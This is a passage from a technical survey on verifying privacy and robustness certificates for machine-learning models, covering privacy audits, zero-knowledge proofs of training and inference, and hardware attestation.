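An audit can detect only the privacy loss that its attack exposes. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit that measured an ε of 1.6 where the theoretical limit was 8. The true value could be anywhere in between, so a provider who had added somewhat less noise than claimed might also have passed. Nobody knows how to construct the best attack in general. Stronger attacks also tend to need the provider's intermediate weights or some of its data, which the provider may have good reason to keep secret.

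The number of models also limits the result. If a provider publishes the record along with the model, the attack is always right. Even then, with 1,000 models of each kind, an auditor who wants 99% confidence can show only that ε is at least about 5.2, because zero false positives in 1,000 attempts is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.5%.

Auditors can prove a higher lower limit on ε if they assume that the privacy loss has the shape Gaussian noise would give it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) tested this on code with a deliberate bug, which clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The assumption raised the best lower limit from below 10 to above 35, which shows that the code was completely broken.

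If the provider is dishonest, more computing power or better attacks cannot fix the problem. The backdoor theorem in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* concerns black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the models that training returns. It shows that if secure digital signatures exist, every differentially private training algorithm has a counterpart with no privacy guarantee, and no efficient black-box audit can tell the two apart. The same is true of an auditor who can only query a finished model.

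Most cryptographers accept the assumption about signatures, since software updates and secure websites depend on them. Earlier results had shown that black-box audits can need an impractical number of samples. This theorem is stronger because it shows that extra samples don't help.

A related danger is that the provider may not know about the flaw. In *VDDP*, Sun and He (2025) found that somebody can hide a backdoor in a differential privacy library and that outsiders can't detect it from the results.

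The theorem does not apply to an auditor who takes part in the training. That is how the cryptographic methods avoid it.

### Proving each step of training

Confidential-DPproof was the first system to prove in zero knowledge that a provider had followed DP-SGD. The provider and an auditor go through five steps:

1. They agree on the training algorithm and its settings, including the clipping limit, noise multiplier, batch size and number of iterations.
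2. The provider commits to the training data, so that it can't change the data later.
3. They generate a random seed together. Neither side can control it, and only the provider learns it.
4. The provider trains the model. For every iteration, it proves that it used the seed to choose the batch and draw the noise, that it clipped each example's gradient, and that it updated the weights correctly.
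5. The auditor runs a privacy accountant on the agreed settings to get ε.

The commitment works one bit at a time. For a bit $x$, the provider holds a random string $M$. The auditor holds a secret key $\Delta$, which is the same for every bit, and the string

$$K = M \oplus x\Delta.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ compares two strings position by position and gives 1 where they differ. So $K$ equals $M$ if the bit is 0, and $M \oplus \Delta$ if it is 1. To open the commitment, the provider reveals $x$ and $M$, and the auditor checks that they match $K$. To claim that a committed 0 was a 1, the provider would have to send $M \oplus \Delta$, which requires guessing the key. The auditor learns nothing about the bit before the commitment is opened, because $M$ is random.

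The two sides can also compute with committed bits. If each side combines its strings for two bits using $\oplus$, the results form a valid commitment to the $\oplus$ of those bits, with no messages exchanged. Multiplication requires messages, and training involves a huge number of multiplications, so proving a training step takes far longer than running it.

Neither side should choose the seed alone, because a provider could train many times and keep the seed that gave the most accurate model or the weakest noise, and an auditor could subtract the noise from the result. The provider therefore commits to a random string $k$, the auditor replies with a random string $r$, and the seed is $k \oplus r$. For example, if $k$ is 1011 and $r$ is 0110, the seed is 1101. The provider can't control the seed because it fixed $k$ before seeing $r$, and the auditor can't compute the seed because it never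 sees $k$.

A standard formula then turns the seed into noise. A generator expands the seed into numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ between 0 and 1, and

$$z = \sqrt{-2 \ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2)$$

follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. The provider multiplies $z$ by the noise multiplier and the clipping limit, and proves every part of this calculation. A provider who skipped a clip or shrank the noise could not complete the proof.

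### What the definition of certified privacy allows

The proof itself must not leak the data, and the checks must work against a provider who cheats. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* uses a definition from the 2024 paper by Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues that covers both. A certified (ε, δ)-differentially private scheme has to meet three conditions:

- If both sides are honest, the result is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the auditor always accepts.
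- If only the provider is honest, the result is still (ε, δ)-differentially private, even if the auditor has unlimited computing power.
- If only the auditor is honest, the result is $(\varepsilon, \delta + C\gamma)$-differentially private, where $\gamma$ is the probability that the auditor catches the provider and stops.

Under the last condition, a provider can commit a large privacy violation only by accepting a large risk of being caught. For the schemes in the paper, $C$ is $e^{\varepsilon}$. With ε = 1, a provider who accepts a 1% chance of being caught could add at most 0.027 to δ. That is thousands of times larger than a typical δ of 10⁻⁵, so the penalty for being caught has to be serious. The condition assumes that the dishonest provider has limited computing power.

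### Confidential-DPproof trained only the last layer

Shamsabadi and colleagues trained a classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Longer training made the model more accurate but less private.

| Time to train and prove | Accuracy | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |

An accuracy of 91% with an ε of 0.55 is excellent, but the proof covers only the training of a logistic regression, a model with one layer of weights. Its inputs were lists of features that another network, already trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, had extracted from the images. The result is private for the people in the CIFAR-10 data, because the feature network was not trained on that data, but it does not protect the ImageNet photographs, which Shamsabadi and colleagues treat as public. They say that proving the training of a complex network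 would take too much computation to be practical in most cases.

The full run had only 225 iterations. A similar experiment on MNIST, with 55 iterations, reached 98% accuracy with an ε of 0.74, also in about 100 hours. Gradients take up most of the time. Computing and clipping one gradient inside the proof takes about 1.5 seconds for an example with 4,096 features. Drawing the noise takes 4.6 seconds, but happens only once per batch.

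The reported ε also needs some caution. The system shuffles the data, but its accountant assumes Poisson sampling, a mismatch that Chua and colleagues warned about. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that proving Poisson sampling would add negligible overhead. They also define neighbouring datasets as differing by one replaced record, so a buyer should check that the accountant allows for the larger change this can cause.

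Sun and He also raise the problem that the system draws its noise in floating-point arithmetic. This may cause privacy loss that the stated ε doesn't include, like the leaks that SampCert's sampler prevents.

### VeriDP produces a small proof that anyone can check

In Confidential-DPproof, the auditor must stay connected for the whole run, and the checking work grows with the number of iterations. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. The provider works alone and produces a proof for each iteration. Each proof also confirms that the previous one was valid, so a checker needs only the last one.

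The provider commits to the data with a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints of longer data. It hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Once the provider publishes that hash, it can't change the dataset without being detected. Showing that a record belongs to a dataset of 60,000 takes about 16 other hashes from the tree, and the proof checks this for every record in every batch.

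Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested three types of network, each with 20 batches.

| | Two-layer network | Convolutional network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 101,770 | 421,642 | 11,173,962 |
| Time to prove | 53 seconds | 218 seconds | 86 minutes |
| Peak memory | 0.4 GB | 0.8 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Size of the final proof | 3.9 KB | 4.1 KB | 4.1 KB |
| Time to check | 3.2 ms | 2.4 ms | 5.0 ms |

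The proof is smaller than most emails. Checking it usually took 2 to 6 milliseconds regardless of the network's size, though checking one longer ResNet18 run took 30. These figures are for whole networks, not just the last layer.

The provider has to do the computation for the proof, and the test runs were short. The longest ResNet18 run covered about 3,200 images and took 7.4 hours to prove, or roughly 8.3 seconds per image. At that speed, proving a single pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take almost five days, and training usually needs many passes. The tests used one processor core, so using more cores could shorten the time, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that memory is the main obstacle to larger runs.

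VeriDP has a weaker defence against a provider who searches for a good seed. It has no auditor to supply $r$, so the provider computes $r$ as a hash of its own commitment to $k$ and details of the run, such as the iteration number. The provider can't choose the seed directly, but before publishing anything it can try many values of $k$, train a model with each, and prove only the run it prefers. Each trial needs only ordinary training, which takes much less computation than a proof. Picking the best of many runs uses the private data again, but the accountant counts only one run.

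To address this risk, Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest measures that include publishing the commitment before training and adding public randomness that the provider could not have predicted. A buyer should insist on the public randomness, because publishing the commitment early doesn't help if the provider has already tried many seeds.

The algorithm, as written in the paper, also adds too much noise. It averages the clipped gradients and then adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, whereas DP-SGD normally adds that noise to the sum before dividing. With 32 images per batch, this gives 32 times the noise that the accountant's formula requires. This is the opposite of the bug that Tramèr and colleagues found. It is safe for privacy but would greatly reduce accuracy.

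The proof computes the noise using approximations, including a table of 256 angles. The paper shows that each noise value is close to an exact Gaussian one and concludes that the approximations add a small amount to δ. Closeness alone doesn't guarantee this, because two sets of values can be very close and still differ in their last digits in a way that reveals the input. Voráček and Hein broke randomized smoothing this way.

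The paper is inconsistent about whether its proof covers the privacy accounting. One passage says the proof includes the calculation of the privacy loss, but another says it does not certify the accounting or the choice of settings. The settings are public, so a buyer can and should calculate the privacy loss separately.

### Checking the answer instead of the training

Both of these systems repeat all of DP-SGD inside a proof. They have to, because the privacy of DP-SGD comes from what happens at each step, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* avoids this by using a training method whose privacy depends only on the final result.

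The method works for convex problems, in which the error has a single valley and no other low points to get stuck in. Logistic regression is one example. Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

$$F(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(w, x_j) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2,$$

where $f(w, x_j)$ is the error on record $x_j$. The last term, called a regularizer, pulls the weights towards a fixed starting point $w_0$.

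Finding the minimum can take many passes through the data, but checking it takes only one. At the minimum the gradient of $F$ is zero, so the checker computes the gradient for each of the $n$ records at the provider's $w$, averages them, adds the regularizer's gradient, and checks that the result is close to zero.

For example, suppose the records are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the error is $(w - x)^2/2$, $\lambda$ is 1 and $w_0$ is 0. The provider claims that the minimum is at $w = 1.5$. The three gradients there are 0.5, −0.5 and −4.5, which average −1.5. The regularizer's gradient is 1.5, so the total is zero, and the checker can confirm the claim without knowing how the provider found 1.5.

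The regularizer also limits how much any record can affect the answer. Suppose no record's gradient is longer than $L$. Replacing one record then changes the average gradient by at most $2L/n$, so the old minimum has a gradient of at most $2L/n$ in the new problem. Because of the regularizer, the gradient grows by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The new minimum is therefore at most

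$$\frac{2L}{\lambda n}$$

away from the old one. An approximate answer whose gradient has length $t$ is, by the same reasoning, within $t/\lambda$ of the true minimum. Adding enough Gaussian noise to cover these distances makes the result private. The provider has to prove only that the gradient is small and that it added the right noise.

To get close to the best possible accuracy, the method repeats this in phases. The first phase uses half of the records, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each phase starts from the noisy answer of the previous one. Every record belongs to one phase, so the whole proof needs at most $n$ gradients. With 60,000 records there are 16 phases.

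Each phase allows a small error, so a dishonest provider could pick, from the answers that pass the check, one that reveals something about records from other phases. The method prevents this by shrinking the allowed error as the number of phases grows. Half of ε covers a record's effect on its own phase, and the other half covers everything a provider could hide in the errors of all the phases together.

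### How long the regularization method takes

It was tested on MNIST-sized data, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels and a model that only had to tell zeros from other digits. Verification took about 3 hours on a laptop (33 hours in the first preprint), and the gradients account for almost all of that time. The proof also needs 12,544 noise values, but generating and committing to all of them takes about two seconds at a typical noise level.

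Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours on MNIST. It had to prove 55 batches of 4,096 gradients, or about 225,000 in total, which is just under four times as many as the new method needs. (The paper misprints the total as 255,280 and reports a reduction of more than fourfold.) The rest of the difference in time comes from other factors, including the number of features and the hardware, so the comparison is only rough.

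The paper's claim that verification takes less work than training refers to the number of gradients. Verification still takes far more time, since training without any cryptography took less than 20 seconds on a GPU.

The paper reports that the full verification sends about 132,000 gigabits between the two sides and takes 6.9 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Sending that much data at that speed would take about 15 days, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

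The same approach can certify a form of unlearning. After removing some records, a provider proves that the new weights nearly minimize the error on the remaining records and that it added fresh noise. The proof requires computing one gradient per remaining record.

### Which proofs can a provider ship?

A certificate has to convince people who weren't there when the provider made it. Confidential-DPproof's proofs can't do this, because the auditor knows the secret key $\Delta$, and anyone with that key can open a commitment to 0 as a commitment to 1. Together, the provider and the auditor could produce a perfect record of a training run that never happened, so the record proves nothing to a third party.

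The auditor can sign a statement that the proof succeeded, and the provider can give that statement to the buyer. It may well be useful, but the buyer has to trust the auditor, as with the digital signatures that Necula and Lee contrasted with proofs.

Checking a publicly verifiable proof requires no secret key. VeriDP's proofs are publicly verifiable, so they can go in the same file as the model. The regularization method can also produce such proofs in principle. The auditor contributes only random bits, which need not be secret and can come from a public source such as NIST's randomness beacon, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. Mixing several sources is safer, because the result is random as long as one of them is. But the version that took 3 hours uses the same kind of secret-key commitments as Confidential-DPproof, so only the auditor can rely on its proof. Nobody has reported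 how long a public version would take.

| | Confidential-DPproof | VeriDP | Regularization method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider proves | Every DP-SGD step | Every DP-SGD step | A small gradient and correct noise |
| Largest model tested | Logistic regression on ready-made features | ResNet18, 11 million parameters | Logistic regression on 784 pixels |
| Longest test | About 100 hours, complete training | 7.4 hours, about 3,200 images | About 3 hours, complete training |
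| Who determines the randomness | Provider and auditor | Provider | Provider and auditor |
| Who can check the proof | The auditor who took part | Anyone | The auditor, as implemented |

Even a publicly verifiable proof shows only that the provider ran the stated algorithm on the committed data. As Cebere and colleagues point out, it does not show that the algorithm is as private as claimed. If the developers of Backpropagation Clipping had written a zero-knowledge proof for their code as it stood, the proof would have passed, with noise 4,096 times too small. A buyer therefore also needs a sound argument that the stated algorithm is private, preferably one checked by a proof assistant. An audit is a useful extra test here, because it can catch a mistake in the algorithm that every proof faithfully repeats. (Where the committed data came from is a separate question, which these proofs leave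 open.)

### The distance to large language models

Training VaultGemma, the billion-parameter model from the previous section, took roughly 52 billion gradients (100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each). VeriDP needs about 8.3 seconds per image for a network with 11 million parameters, and in its tests the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, proving VaultGemma's training would take about a million years on one processor core.

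This is a crude estimate. Larger batches would spread some of the proving work over more examples, and a provider could use many cores at once, but a sequence of 1,024 tokens takes much more work per parameter than the estimate allows for. Proofs would have to take many thousands of times less computation before anyone could certify a run like this one, and VaultGemma is small for a language model.

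Other recent work gives proofs for simpler computations. Sun and He verify the noise in statistics that several servers compute together. *PAC to the Future* (Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) verifies a different kind of privacy guarantee for clustering, small classifiers and database queries.

With a large model, the most realistic use is to certify only a last layer. A provider could take a language model trained on public text, use it to turn each private record into a list of features, and fit a small classifier to those features with the regularization method. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of records and the number of features. Based on the laptop timings, a yes-or-no classifier with 4,096 features and a million private records would take about ten days to verify. The certificate would cover the people in those million records, but not anyone whose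 text was used to train the language model.

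## Tying a certificate to the model that is running

A certificate applies to one exact set of weights, but most users see only a model's answers, so a provider could certify one model and run another. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a service can save money by secretly using a smaller model. *NANOZK* adds that users also can't detect heavy quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits) or reused old replies.

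Anyone who has the weights can avoid this problem by running the certified file. If the weights are secret, the user needs either a cryptographic proof for each answer or a signed statement from the hardware that ran the model.

### Open weights

A certificate for a published model can identify the file by its hash. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same result. The provider signs the hash, and the buyer does the following:

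1. Compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the certificate.
2. Check the provider's signature.
3. Run the checker on the same file.
4. Load that file into the program that answers queries.

The third step matters most, because if the checker accepts the file, the claim is true of those weights whoever sent them. The hash and signature matter more when the buyer relies on somebody else's check. Tobler and colleagues' certifier needed 19 hours to compute the constants for its CIFAR-10 network, so a hospital might prefer to have a testing laboratory do this once and sign the hash of the network. The hospital would have to trust the laboratory, but it could quickly confirm that it had the same network.

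Hashing is fast even for large models. In tests reported in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), hashing the 15 GB of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took about 27 seconds. The certificate should also include hashes of any other files that affect the answer, such as a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads.

### What a hash misses

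A matching hash shows that the buyer has the right bytes. It doesn't show what the surrounding software does with them.

Preprocessing can change what a radius means. Suppose an image's pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the software divides them by 0.25 before passing them to the network. All distances become four times as large, so a certified radius of 0.141 at the network's input covers a change of only about 0.035 to the image itself.

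Converting the model to another file format can also change the function it computes. TorchLean's shared graph prevents this in the parts of the pipeline it covers. Running the model with a different numerical library can change the rounding in its calculations.

Quantization changes the weights themselves. Suppose a version of the toy network outputs $0.94|x|$ and answers "near" when the output is below 1. At $\hat{x} = 0.4$, a certified radius of 0.65 is valid, because the answer stays "near" until $x$ reaches about 1.064. If a converter stores every weight as a multiple of 1/8, it rounds 0.94 up to 1. At $x = 1.04$, which is 0.64 from $\hat{x}$ and therefore within the certified radius, the original network outputs 0.978 and answers "near", but the converted one outputs 1.04 and answers "far".

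If the converter writes a new file, its hash won't match the certificate, and the buyer will notice. But some software quantizes a model while loading it, in which case the file on disk still matches.

Zhong and colleagues measured how quantization affects real networks, because their proof system works only with whole numbers. On digit classifiers with ReLUs, using 14-bit numbers changed the results of the robustness calculation by at most 0.03%. The change was 6.3% for a digit classifier that used the smooth function tanh instead of ReLUs, and 12.6% for a tiny income classifier with 8-bit numbers.

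The safest approach is to convert the model first and certify the converted version. Alternatively, the provider can prove that conversion changes each class's score by at most $\eta$ everywhere in the certified region. The margin between two classes then falls by at most $2\eta$, so the certificate remains valid if the proven margin is larger than $2\eta$. Comparing the two models on test inputs isn't enough to prove the bound $\eta$.

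### Secret weights

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the example of an insurance company that uses a secret model to decide claims. The company can link a certificate to each decision in three steps:

1. **Commit.** The company publishes a commitment $c$ to its weights.
2. **Prove the property.** It gives a zero-knowledge proof that the weights in $c$ have the certified property.
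3. **Prove each answer.** With every decision, it gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model in $c$ produced it from the customer's data.

For the last step, the customer knows the commitment $c$, the input $x$ and the answer $y$. The company proves that it knows weights $w$ and a random value $\rho$ with

$$\text{Commit}(w; \rho) = c \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_w(x) = y.$$

The random value stops anyone from testing a guess at the weights against $c$. The proof needs both conditions, because a cheating company could satisfy the second alone by inventing weights that give whatever answer it likes. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a proof of inference with only the second condition.

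Both proofs must also refer to the same $c$. If they use different kinds of commitment, the provider must also prove that both commitments contain the same weights. All customers must see the same $c$, or the provider could use a different model for each customer. A proof of private training can be linked to these proofs too, if it shows that the training produced the weights in $c$.

Tying a certificate to the running model is only as useful as the property it certifies. Luck and colleagues show that a provider who knows the test data in advance can train a model that passes a cryptographic audit but does badly on new data.

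### Proving that a hidden network is robust

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies fairness to one person at a time. The model's decision must stay the same when the person's sensitive features, such as gender, change and the other features move by less than a certain radius. For each possible value of the sensitive features, this is a local robustness claim about the other features, so FairProof computes a radius for each value and reports the smallest.

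To find a radius, FairProof searches the flat-sided regions on which the ReLU network is linear, starting with the one that contains the person's data. It repeatedly crosses the nearest wall it has not yet crossed, and stops when the decision changes at the nearest wall. The proof confirms that the regions come from the committed weights, that the distances are right, and that the search crossed the walls in the correct order. To save computation, FairProof measures the distance to the infinite plane containing each wall, which can make the radius smaller but never larger.

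Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of two to eight neurons each. For a loan dataset, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average to generate and was 43.5 KB, and customers can check such proofs in seconds. Each proof also shows that the decision came from the committed weights, so FairProof covers the last two steps of the chain. The provider must prepare data about every region in advance, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The proof also reveals how many walls the search crossed.

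Zhong and colleagues avoid the search by using CROWN's linear bounds. The provider computes the bounds as usual, and the zero-knowledge proof only has to show that they are valid. For a ReLU, this means showing that the upper line meets the graph at both ends of the interval and that the lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1.

Smooth functions such as tanh are harder, because a line must stay above a curve at infinitely many points. But the gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where their slopes are equal. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at most twice, so checking four points is enough. The proof must not reveal which of those points lie inside the interval, because the interval depends on the secret weights. Zhong and colleagues therefore use one slightly stricter set of conditions that covers every case.

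The table gives the results for digit classifiers, per image and on one processor core.

| Network | Proving time (s) | Checking time (s) | Proof size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons per hidden layer, ReLU | 23 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, ReLU | 102 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, ReLU | 226 | 9.6 | 17 |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, tanh | 334 | 14.3 | 32 |

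CROWN itself takes 0.44 seconds on the four-layer ReLU network, so a buyer who had the weights could recompute the bounds about 20 times faster than they could check the proof. The cryptography is worth using only if the weights have to stay secret. FairProof couldn't handle even the smallest network in the table. On a network that both systems can handle, Zhong and colleagues' proofs took about half as long to produce, but FairProof's were smaller and faster to check.

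Zhong and colleagues measured a version whose cryptographic components don't yet hide the weights, and they estimate that hiding them would multiply the proving time by a small constant. They also haven't proven a limit on the error from using whole numbers, though it was small in their tests. They say that a rival system, Azkaban, accounts for this error but takes longer to produce proofs, and that its proofs are much larger.

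The method in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) hides the customer's input as well as the weights, and completes a check in 0.1 to 200 seconds. But according to Zhong and colleagues, it assumes that the provider follows the protocol, so it is unsuitable for a buyer who distrusts the provider.

A Lipschitz certificate might be a better fit when the weights are secret. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced efficient zero-knowledge proofs for spectral norms and other calculations, and used them to prove the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The Lipschitz margin test needs the same norms. A provider could prove the Lipschitz constants once, then send each customer the scores with a proof that they came from the committed model. The customer could calculate the certified radius from the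 scores and the constants, without a new robustness proof. However, scores reveal more about the model than a single answer does.

### Proving each answer

Proofs of inference used to be far too slow for language models. A researcher's note, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that proving one token from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, takes 1.5 seconds, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier. According to the note, the overhead is still typically more than 1,000 times what it takes to run the model.

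*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves entire replies, not just single tokens. Spreading the work over several machines raised its rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. The table compares its single-machine results with those of three other systems. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures for a 2025 preprint by Xie and colleagues and for the company Attestable come from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

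| System and model | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | 174 tokens per minute | 1–3.7 s | – |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | 1–3.7 s | – |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 s per run | 2.36 s | 183 KB |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | 150 s per token | – | – |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | 53 tokens per second | 0.16–0.65 s | 4.4–7.9 MiB |

The hardware differs too much for a direct comparison. Xie and colleagues used one processor core, for example, while Attestable used an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. At 150 seconds per token, a 1,000-token reply would take more than 41 hours to prove. Attestable's rate would make proofs practical for everyday use, but as of August 2026 the company had not said which proof system it uses. Outsiders therefore can't judge how hard its proofs would be to forge, which matters most to a distrustful buyer.

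These systems usually produce proofs about a version of the model that uses whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) identifies this as a cause of lost precision. Attestable, for instance, rounds the numbers in its matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. The certificate has to be about the integer or fixed-point version, not the floating-point original. An advantage of this version is that the order of addition does not affect the result.

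Weaker guarantees take much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all intermediate values of a run and reveals some of them for checking. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12.4. The proof is about 3.4 MB and includes some of the weights. The method's security depends on an assumption about how the internal values of different models differ, rather than on standard cryptography.

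Proofs can also help when a model's weights are open but the model is too large for the user's computer. The method in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) lets a user run Llama 2-70B on someone else's machine while storing 179 MB, compared with 140 GB for the full model.

If the model uses external tools, such as web search, proving the model's computation isn't enough. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a dishonest provider could tamper with the tools instead.

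### Hardware attestation

Another method takes much less computation but relies on special hardware. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts the memory of the program inside it, so that even the machine's operator can't read or change it through other software. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key that the chip maker vouches for.

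To use this evidence, called an attestation, a buyer sends a random number and receives a signed statement that includes it, which proves the statement is new. The buyer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then compares the program's hash with the expected one.

Language models also need a GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which an Intel processor signs a statement about the software and an NVIDIA GPU supplies a report about itself. The GPU releases the session keys only if this evidence is valid, and the hardware encrypts all data between the two chips. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the encrypted link adds less than 7% overhead when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

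*Laminator* (2024) uses attestation to sign statements about a model's properties. A Python script inside an Intel processor's secure environment measures a property such as accuracy. The processor then signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test data. For accuracy, this added at most 0.35% to the running time.

Laminator's robustness statement gives the model's accuracy on a set of attacked inputs, so it doesn't rule out other counterexamples. But the script can do any computation Python can, so it could run one of the checkers from earlier sections. The buyer would learn that the checker had accepted a model with a particular hash, without seeing the weights, and the provider would avoid the large overhead of a zero-knowledge proof.

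Signing individual answers is relatively expensive for small models. It takes 23 to 32 milliseconds, and Laminator's smallest network needs less than 1 millisecond to load and answer. A faster way is to have the processor vouch once for an ordinary signing key, then use that key for each answer. The remaining overhead was 17 to 117%, most of it usually from hashing the model again. (The paper's table gives 0.17 to 1.17%, but its own timings show that these are ratios mislabelled as percentages.)

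Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the approach to large language models, using an Intel processor and an H100 GPU. For Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how much time hashing and signing add to a run that already uses secure hardware.

| Operation | Without statement | With statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 268.3 min | 268.8 min |
| Quantization | 774 s | 813 s |
| Multiple-choice test (MMLU) | 7.7 min | 7.9 min |
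| Chat session with 50 questions | 227 s | 256 s |
| Single answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |

The single answer takes three times as long because the system hashes the whole 15 GB model for it, while a chat session spreads the hashing time over many answers.

The quantization statement contains the hashes of the original and quantized models, along with the settings, so a buyer can trace the running model back to the published one even though the file was converted. The statement doesn't extend the original model's robustness certificate to the quantized model, which needs its own check.

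Attestation is also far more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for large training runs. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in about 6.7 hours, and attestation added at most 24 minutes. That run wasn't private, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to attest private training on older GPUs. A secure processor adds the noise, updates the model, and repeats a random sample of the GPU's work to catch cheating.

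### Trusting the chip maker

A buyer who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip maker's design and its handling of keys, because an attestation is not a proof that anyone can check from first principles. Someone who extracted a processor's signing key could sign false statements about any model, and Laminator cites attacks that have obtained such keys.

Physical access is a particular concern if the provider owns the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantee, and noze reports that NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A buyer is therefore better off if an independent cloud company runs the hardware, although *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that the buyer must trust that company to protect the hardware.

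The signature also shows only which program ran. As *Laminator* acknowledges, an attestation of private training doesn't show that the training code was correct, and neither does a zero-knowledge proof. Somebody has to inspect the program, confirm that it produces the expected hash, and keep the list of approved hashes up to date.

Commercial services don't always make this possible. Google's system for private AI compares attestations with internal reference values, according to noze, so Google does that check itself. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of services that advertise attestation, found one that didn't reveal enough for users to verify which code was running. As of May 2026, another service's signed start-up script let the operator log in to the machine. The attestation was accurate, but a user would have had to read the script to discover that the operator had this access.

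## Assumptions that no certificate can check

If the checker works, an accepted certificate shows that a stated claim is true, but not that it is the claim the buyer needs or that the data, software and hardware behind it are what the buyer assumes. Most ways to reduce these risks lie outside the certificate.

### The wrong statement

The region that a local robustness claim covers is easy to write down, but it differs from the set of changes that happen to real images.

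Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right turns off 20 pixels on one side and turns on 20 on the other, so the straight-line distance between the two images is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. Leino and colleagues certified digit images at two radii, the larger of which was 1.58. The shift is about four times that radius, so the certificate does not cover it, even though hardly anyone would notice the change.

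The same radius can also be too large. Deleting a decimal point drawn as two white pixels moves an image by only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If a network that reads prices is certified robust at radius 1.58 around an image of "1.50", it must give the same answer when the point is deleted and the price becomes "150". The certificate therefore guarantees that the network misreads at least one of the two images.

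A provider can do better by certifying a specific kind of change. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 2.8, which is outside the radius. But all the brightened images lie on one line,

$$x = \hat{x} + t\,(1, 1, \ldots, 1), \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.1,$$

so a verifier can treat $t$ as the only unknown input. Exact verifiers and linear bounds can both handle this region because its constraints are linear. Rotations are harder, because the pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. In any case, somebody has to decide which changes to list, and an attacker with a sticker isn't restricted to the list.

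A robust answer can also simply be wrong. More than a fifth of the CIFAR-10 predictions that Tobler and colleagues' certifier accepted were wrong.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI model formalize a code library and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They welcome the result but point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As AI makes proofs cheaper to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove. (Their employer sells verification services, but the logical point doesn't depend on that.)

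### Inputs that arrive after the certificate

Each new input needs its own certificate, so the buyer has to run the check during deployment and decide what to do when it fails. This is practical for a Lipschitz certificate, which takes a few milliseconds per prediction, but not for a tree of cases that takes an hour.

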